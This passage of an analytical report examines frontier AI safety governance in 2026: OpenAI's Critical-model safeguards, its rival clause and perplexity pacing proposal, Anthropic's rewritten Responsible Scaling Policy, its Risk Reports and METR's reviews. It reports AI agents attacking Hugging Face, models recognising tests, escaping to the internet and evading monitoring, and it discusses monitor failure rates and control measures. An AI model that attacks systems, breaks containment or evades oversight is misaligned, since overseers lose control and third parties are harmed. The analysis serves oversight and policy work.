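The Hugging Face attack exposed a different weakness. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards in its public products at the time to the agents it was testing. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. A safety case for a Critical model therefore has to show that the safeguards work and that they are switched on everywhere they are needed. Besides monitoring Astra's tool use inside the company, OpenAI now encrypts saved versions of the model and requires alignment tests before staff can use a new version. The public evidence about these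 internal measures is mostly description, with fewer test results than for the public product.

### Who accepted the case

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders both used a fuller Safeguards Report to judge the case. The group made a recommendation, and the leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The report remains internal, and OpenAI says it contains details that could help attackers.

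The secrecy is partly justified, since describing what the monitors miss would help people get past them. But the public summary does not explain why an 8.5% failure rate in one layer, a known set of repaired jailbreaks and a 12% attack rate in AISI's simulation add up to an acceptable risk. The full report may explain this. Outside testers contributed evidence on particular questions, but OpenAI does not report that any of them judged the case as a whole.

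The published evidence shows that Astra is harder to misuse than Sol on almost every test that OpenAI reports, and that it oversteps its limits much less often. But Astra is also far better at hacking, and OpenAI has not stated what standard the safeguards must meet for a model with that ability, so the evidence does not establish whether these improvements are enough.

### Safety cases for training, and reviews at each stage

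OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, less than a month after releasing Astra, and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and how to investigate incidents in which models misbehave. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

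These guidelines apply to training, so they would not have required a safety case for Astra's release. But they address the internal side of the second pathway, for which there is the least public evidence.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's path from training to release into three stages, with a review before the model moves to the next. During research, OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox. When staff begin to use it, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. On release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training now runs without an internet connection. Work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research job's output within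 35 seconds of an order.

The 35-second limit is much easier to check than "sufficiently minimize". An auditor could order an unannounced halt and time it. The limit would not have helped much in June, when staff saw a warning related to the Hugging Face attack and decided not to stop the test, because the 35 seconds start only when someone orders a halt. The automatic stop deals with that problem better, provided the monitor detects the connection.

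Containment should also make AISI's scenario, in which someone leaves internet access on by mistake, much rarer inside OpenAI. It can't do this for customers, many of whom give their agents internet access on purpose. For them, OpenAI still relies on Astra's own behaviour and on a monitor that may act late.

Reviews at each stage could catch a dangerous model before hundreds of employees use it. But their reliability depends on the tests they use, and a model that recognises a test in the research stage may also recognise the next one. Investigating incidents could help, because it shows how a model behaved when it was attacking something real. Anthropic investigated its own incidents and found problems that its earlier tests had missed.

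To close the largest gap, OpenAI would have to write safety cases for releases too and state in them how much risk it would accept. Reviewers could then dispute the number, or the argument that the safeguards keep risk within it, instead of debating what "sufficiently" means. An outside reviewer would also need to see the evidence. OpenAI could give AISI the full Safeguards Report without publishing it. It gave AISI's testers similar access when they attacked GPT-5.6, letting them read its internal policy and see the monitors' decisions.

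## OpenAI's clause on rivals and its proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's release conditions can also change because of what a competitor does. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI has said since April 2025 that it "may adjust" its own requirements, provided that it:

- rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
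- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

The clause drew immediate criticism, which Fortune (2025) reported the next day. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* described the clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure.

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause. It promised to announce any adjustment, so the lack of an announcement is fairly informative. But OpenAI could respond to a rival without invoking the clause. It has never stated how much risk "sufficiently minimize" allows, so its Safety Advisory Group could accept weaker safeguards for the next model and still find that they met the standard. Outsiders would learn of the change only if OpenAI chose to call it an adjustment.

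### How much harm a second release adds

The argument for the clause is about marginal harm, the harm that one company's release adds to what would have happened anyway. Suppose 100 people want to use AI for a serious attack, and each would have a 1% chance of success with an unprotected model. If OpenAI drops its safeguards when nobody else has, the expected number of successful attacks rises from zero to one. If a rival's unprotected model is already helping 90 of these people, the expected number rises only from 0.9 to 1. Strict safeguards would then prevent an expected 0.1 attacks, while still blocking legitimate users and sending some customers to the less careful company.

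This assumes the two models are equally good at helping attackers. If OpenAI's model gave each attacker a 2% chance of success, dropping its safeguards would raise the expected number of successful attacks from 0.9 to 2.0. Gaps of this size exist, for example between Astra and Sol in Irregular's tests. A rival's unprotected model at Sol's level would do little to justify releasing Astra without safeguards.

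The rival might also withdraw its unprotected model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after launching it. If OpenAI had already loosened its requirements because of the rival's model, OpenAI's own product could become the easiest source of dangerous help. When OpenAI announced the clause, it did not commit to restoring the old requirements in such a case.

OpenAI's fourth condition requires its safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's, so OpenAI can lower them only to just above the rival's level. The rival can't then cite OpenAI to justify lowering its own safeguards, because OpenAI's are still better. This should answer the main objection to the clause, which is that each developer could cite the other and standards would only ever fall.

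But this works only if the companies can measure each other's safeguards. Suppose two developers with clauses like OpenAI's both start at 10 on an imaginary scale of protection. Each underestimates the other's safeguards by two points and lowers its own to one point above that estimate. The first developer estimates its rival at 8 and moves to 9. The second estimates the first at 7 and moves to 8. The first then estimates the second at 6 and moves to 7, and the safeguards will keep falling even though both developers are following their rules honestly.

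A company can easily underrate a rival's safeguards, because it knows about all its own monitors and account bans but may know the rival's safeguards mainly from published jailbreaks. The third condition might not stop the slide either, because each step could be too small to increase the overall risk "meaningfully".

### Why each developer is tempted

The same problem can arise even when nobody makes a mistake, as a simple game shows. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep a burdensome release condition. The illustrative payoffs below represent how good each outcome is for each company, with A's first.

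| | B keeps its condition | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its condition | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A drops it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its condition, A gets 3 for keeping its own and 4 for dropping it, perhaps because it releases sooner and wins customers. If B drops its condition, A gets 0 for keeping its own and 1 for dropping it. Dropping is better for A in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both drop their conditions and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept them.

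Suppose B promises to keep its condition as long as A does, and reliable verification lets B see what A is doing in time to respond. A can no longer get 4 by dropping its condition, because B would drop its own too. A now gets 3 if it keeps its condition and 1 if it drops it, so it keeps it. If A makes the same promise, B has the same reason to keep its condition.

The verification doesn't have to be perfect. If B notices a breach with probability d, A's expected payoff from dropping its condition is:

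d × 1 + (1 − d) × 4 = 4 − 3d

This is less than 3 when d is greater than one third. False alarms raise the requirement. If B wrongly concludes with probability f that an honest A has cheated, B drops its condition while A is still keeping its own, and A gets 0. Honesty then pays 3 − 3f on average, and A does better by keeping its condition only if

d − f > 1/3

With these payoffs, a check that catches 60% of breaches but also accuses 30% of honest developers would not be good enough.

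OpenAI's clause roughly commits it to keeping its standards if rivals keep theirs, which could in principle help to hold standards up. A rival would have less to gain from cutting corners if it knew OpenAI would respond. This depends largely on whether OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, as it promises to, and it has not explained how it would do that. Even with OpenAI's help, AISI could not confirm that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked, and a competitor would normally have much less access.

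Penalties could also work. A penalty of more than one point for dropping a condition would make keeping it the better choice, whatever the other developer does. California's SB 53 creates a penalty of this kind, but it is small, and the state still has to discover the breach.

The table includes only the two companies. When B punishes A by dropping its own safeguards, the public faces two models without safeguards instead of one, so a conditional promise is most useful when nobody has to carry out the threat.

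### Has competition lowered OpenAI's standards?

Evidence from 2025 suggests some erosion of OpenAI's safety practices. The Decoder noted that the revised framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said it needed automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, some made without a major new training run. It said experts would still carry out "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

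Shorter testing is not always worse, since a program can run tests in an afternoon that once took a team several weeks. But people still need time to read transcripts and investigate strange results, and lack of time was still a problem in September 2026, when Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. A spokesperson then denied that OpenAI had disbanded the team, saying that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and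 for AI self-improvement, who all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

OpenAI does not dispute that senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin argued that no single team now had a complete view, but that was before OpenAI named Jain as the person all the leaders report to.

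The reorganisation might still have weakened the checks. A separate team can be more willing to tell product managers that a model isn't ready, and a team that covers every danger is more likely to notice when two moderate abilities combine into a serious one. However, on 6 August, about a week after the reported change, OpenAI's reviewers concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, so OpenAI could still reach an expensive and unwelcome conclusion.

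The best evidence against erosion is that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI said it did this "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. It had already paused some training in August. In the payoff table, a company that holds back while its rivals carry on gets 0, so a company with those payoffs would not have paused.

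One possible explanation is that OpenAI cares about safety for its own sake, which would give it more reason to keep its conditions. It may also have feared the consequences of another incident, since its agents had attacked a real company in July and California was already investigating. A second attack could easily have done OpenAI more damage than an 11-day delay. It is also uncertain how much the delay hurt OpenAI, because the description comes from OpenAI, which uses it to argue that cautious developers need shared rules.

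Anthropic showed similar restraint in late November, when it delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Neither company waited for the other to agree, so developers may be less tempted to drop a condition than assumed in the table, at least when the delay is short.

OpenAI's two pauses also both came after failures in its own systems. The reports of shortened testing concern precautions that OpenAI takes before anything has gone wrong. Competition could be weakening those precautions even if the company responds seriously to each incident. Delaying a release because a test was unfinished would be more reassuring, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without waiting for AISI to test the final safeguards.

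### From a clause to shared limits

In 2026, OpenAI increasingly argued that developers should slow down together. In June, it called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, a week after Anthropic made a similar statement, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. On 6 September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that developers had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory standards, according to Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on the second day of the September pause, called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents.

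On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman built on this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

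This proposal has the same if-then form as a release condition, but it would apply to the whole industry and take effect earlier, during training. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. They asked for the outcome in the table where both developers keep their conditions, but had not yet proposed the verification that would make it stable.

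### What perplexity measures

Developers train a model in two main stages: pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large amount of text, and then reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often report its logarithm instead, called the loss.

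Perplexity has an advantage over the amount of computing power used in training, the measure in California's SB 53, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. According to Faisal, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold at which SB 53 begins to apply. A limit on computing power could miss models that advance the frontier, whereas perplexity would reflect at least the improvements in pretraining. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track", in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (TheZvi, 2026).

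A developer could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite and it would pass any limit.

An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could use a subtler one. Suppose one token makes up 1% of the test text. The company trains its model to give that token a probability of one in a million wherever it appears, although the model would otherwise have predicted it almost perfectly. The loss rises by 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.14, which makes the perplexity about 15% worse. The model might be nearly as useful as before. To catch this, Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training methods and data, and to train the model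 further to see whether hidden ability returns. They add that some cases would be unclear, such as a company that switches to a different training objective for ordinary research reasons.

A limit would also let unused progress build up. If a developer stopped at the limit for a year but its researchers kept improving their methods, it could catch up very quickly once the limit was lifted. Theft or a leak could also give those methods to a developer that had never agreed to the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well. They still favour the proposal, because a delay is valuable even if developers later make up some of the lost progress, and because companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging compliance, and they note that Pachocki did not name one.

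### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

First, it misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index.

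| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to show the minimum a model can do, but not the maximum. Tests of dangerous abilities have the same weakness, so a limit on loss would not remove the hardest part of a threshold check.

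History supports Kaplan on this point. TheZvi observes that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. But pretraining has improved rapidly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict developers much more now than in 2024.

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that developers can make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's ability, a point on which Larsen and colleagues agree. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks models are more likely to learn to act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones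 contributed to some recent incidents.

The disagreement depends partly on how much reinforcement learning can improve models without better pretraining. If it soon stops producing large gains, a limit on perplexity would slow AI progress considerably. But Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training. In that case, the limit would delay progress less and might make the remaining work more dangerous. They see this as a reason to add other limits, not to reject the perplexity limit.

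Kaplan wants developers to track three things besides loss: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers the limits are meant to address but harder to measure, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Lorica (2026) nevertheless argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor models deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

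The exchange was a small example of "I do it if you do". Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where it stood, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures 12 days later. But each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Outsiders can't check either curve or tell which company a given limit would stop first. Kaplan suggests placing independent auditors inside the companies to verify such figures, including those for models that outsiders cannot use. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one set of test data for all the leading developers.

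## How Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause

Anthropic dealt with the problem of careless rivals by rewriting its whole policy, whereas OpenAI added a clause to its framework. Until February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to stop training and releasing models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Less than nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had reached the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

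### The pause from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Only part of this was definite enough to test, because Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

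Anthropic also said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, made this exception much wider, so that it applied if another developer was "on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also urge the US government to regulate. The pause was therefore conditional well before 2026, but the condition was in a footnote. Williams and Freund write that many people took the pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

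The first version required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. The second version made this threshold a "checkpoint" that called for more testing instead, because Anthropic no longer thought that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, required ASL-3.

Anthropic revised the policy twice more in the two months before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with ASL-3 safeguards, on 22 May 2025. In version 2.1, from 31 March, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. Under that commitment, it would have needed to define ASL-4 tests by the time it built Opus 4.

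Version 2.2 took effect eight days before the release and changed a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security had to stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That is plausible, although a thief who published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model. The public does not know whether Anthropic could have met the old requirement on 22 May, but the timing suggests that the company was at least unsure.

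### Old wording and new

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic called it a comprehensive rewrite. The table compares the wording before the rewrite, as Williams and Freund describe it, with the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Anthropic will not "train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | "We would strongly consider pausing" |
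| AI research threshold | The lower of two: a model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or AI brings about "double the rate of progress" |
| Argument required at that threshold | An "affirmative case" that Anthropic has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | A "strong argument", as a recommendation to the industry |
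| Security against theft by states | Required at higher levels, as ASL-4 | Recommended to the industry |
| Careless rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic does not have to adopt the stronger safeguards it recommends |

Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic started from strict future safeguards and could relax them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts from less strict safeguards and will adopt stricter ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

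They also find that Anthropic "is not lowering any of its existing mitigations". Anthropic commits to keeping the ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do. The rewrite weakened Anthropic's commitment to build stronger safeguards later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer has thresholds for radiological or nuclear weapons. It also no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as a capability under assessment. The release condition that Anthropic set for Mythos-class models six weeks later was therefore outside the policy.

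### What Anthropic promises instead

For each threshold, the policy now lists Anthropic's own plans next to its recommendations for the whole industry. At the AI research threshold, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that it have controls that would stop a malicious employee, including the CEO. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, central records of its AI development, which AI systems would search for threats, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Anthropic does not promise to stop if the security research fails.

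Anthropic sets dates for many of its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls these plans "public goals" and says they are not hard commitments. One goal was to become, by 1 January 2027, at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists it as complete on 6 October 2026, after staff built an automated system and compared its findings with those of bounties held between April and September. Outsiders can see that Anthropic reported success almost three months early, but Anthropic made the comparison itself.

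Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic has to rate the overall risk, explain why the benefits justify it, and disclose where its safeguards departed from those described in the previous report. The CEO and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If they justify going ahead largely because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. That check may be weaker than it sounds, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock market prospectus.

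Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the AI research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions themselves. Since version 3.2, the trust can also request a review at any time. The trust approves the reviewers, who must be experts with no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

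### Promises that depend on competitors

What remains of the pause is in an appendix. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
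- There is strong evidence that every competitor at or near the threshold can make such an argument. The delay lasts until Anthropic's own safeguards are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor has introduced, if it can do so at similar cost. It does not necessarily promise to delay anything in the meantime.

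Neither promise to delay applies when several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely situation. The promises also don't apply when the evidence about other companies is uncertain, because both require it to be clear or strong. Developers have applied the opposite, precautionary rule to capability thresholds, where doubt leads to more safeguards.

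### A threshold that kept changing

Anthropic has revised version 3 four times and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. Two of the revisions changed the definition of the AI research threshold, which Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The policy illustrates doubling with an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, the total gain is ninefold. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' worth of gains, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic must observe or expect this pace, and automated research must plausibly be responsible for much of the increase. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

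In version 3.4, Anthropic stopped counting the threshold as crossed when AI doubles the rate of progress only by keeping it from slowing to half its former speed. It reasoned that this trend might simply continue instead of accelerating. The exclusion fits the aim of detecting runaway self-improvement, but it took effect only a week before 15 July, the date for which Anthropic next assessed its models.

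### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic wrote a narrower pilot report before it rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the pilot. Anthropic published the first full report, *Risk Report* (2026), in February alongside version 3.0 of the policy.

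The second followed on 14 August, ten days before the six-month limit. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its assessment of misalignment with eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" to exist unnoticed. This claim matters because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such a model existed. Anthropic supports it with four weaker claims, that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" given earlier models, adversarial training experiments, the training it actually used and its alignment tests. Together, these can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. But a kind of misalignment that Anthropic's tests can't detect could have been present in the earlier models too, which would undermine two of the four claims at once.

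Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the summer's cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) highlights Anthropic's disclosure that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model, Model 2, that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A policy that applied only at release would not have required Anthropic to disclose Model 2.

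The report also revealed that Anthropic had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). This lapse in practice doesn't contradict Williams and Freund's finding that Anthropic lowered no existing safeguards, which was about the policy. The lapse must have begun by mid-September 2025, when the old policy still applied, so its stricter text did not prevent it. It may not have broken the old rules, which let Anthropic use access controls and monitoring instead of classifiers for sufficiently trusted users. The public learned of the lapse because Anthropic now reports on how its safeguards worked in practice.

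### METR's reviews

METR reviewed two sections of the August report. Neither review was compulsory, because Anthropic had not concluded that any model had passed the AI research threshold. The two reviews' terms therefore differed from those in the policy and from each other.

| | Compulsory review under the policy | Misalignment review, 20 October | AI research review, 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
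| What METR or another reviewer sees | The report with only legally necessary redactions | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else | A private version and extensive other non-public data |
| What Anthropic can remove from the review | Confidential information | Anything; it could also veto publication | Any non-public information |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic removed nothing from it, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

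In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic denied. Anthropic had written in the public report that leading indicators showed AI progress accelerating "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

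Anthropic's statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. In the policy's example, a 1.97-fold speed-up would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold for a doubling. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate of the recent speed-up as roughly twofold, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. A reader who saw only "less than a factor of 2" could easily have imagined 1.3 and felt reassured. In Anthropic's defence, speed is only one of the threshold's requirements, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

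METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. Readers still have to trust METR on the main question, but they no longer have to trust Anthropic alone.

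### A threshold met by forecast

On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its stock market prospectus that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this judgment "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

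Using a forecast is sensible because Anthropic had admitted in an earlier amendment that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to examine, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the things it could not discuss. Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it had in mind or when it expected them.

It is unclear whether this requires an outside review of the next Risk Report. The rule applies to a report that covers a *model* past the threshold, and Anthropic has said only that its expected progress is past it. However, Anthropic's plans for the threshold separately include outside review of its reports. The next report, due by mid-February 2027, will show how Anthropic interprets the rule.

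The old policy would have had larger consequences. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, and required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states, for models that reached it. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke its exception for careless rivals. Anthropic has not publicly shown that it has this security.

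### What outsiders could check, then and now

Outsiders could check only part of Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause. They could have seen a breach if Anthropic had announced that a model was past a threshold and then released it without announcing the required safeguards. But Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards worked, and outsiders couldn't see whether it had stopped training.

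| | What an outsider can check | What depends on Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The old pause | Whether Anthropic released a model without safeguards that its own rating required | The rating, the quality of the safeguards, and whether training had stopped |
| Roadmap | Whether Anthropic reports meeting a goal by its date | Whether it really met the goal |
| Risk Reports | Whether they appear on time and cover the required subjects | The level of risk, and what to redact |
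| Outside review | The terms, and where the reviewer disagrees | Whether a model is past the threshold that makes a review compulsory |
| Promises about competitors | Almost nothing | Whether the evidence about competitors is strong enough |

Version 3 gives outsiders far more to read, and METR's reviews have already corrected the impression left by one important figure. However, outsiders' checks are now mostly limited to whether Anthropic described the risk properly. Under the old policy, they could in some circumstances also have caught Anthropic going ahead when it had promised not to.

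Employees can check more than the public can. They can report suspected violations anonymously, and those who see the full Risk Report can object if the public version is misleading. Version 3.4 of the policy guarantees at least 200 employees access to the full report, whereas earlier versions promised it to all staff with regular clearance.

### The argument over version 3

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its commitment to pause is that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had "not yet arisen", but it wanted to prepare for it.

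Anthropic also argued that the old policy was badly designed. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick biology tests, so those tests could no longer settle whether the risk was low or high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 in a way that made compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken. Williams and Freund also report that a company facing a pause or very costly safeguards has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

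The events of November support that last point. Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met based on a forecast, when it could have waited for firmer evidence. It might not have made that declaration if doing so had meant stopping work. The argument from impossibility is weaker. Anthropic's example was SL5, RAND's highest security level, which RAND describes as "currently not possible", but the level Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations was mainly SL4.

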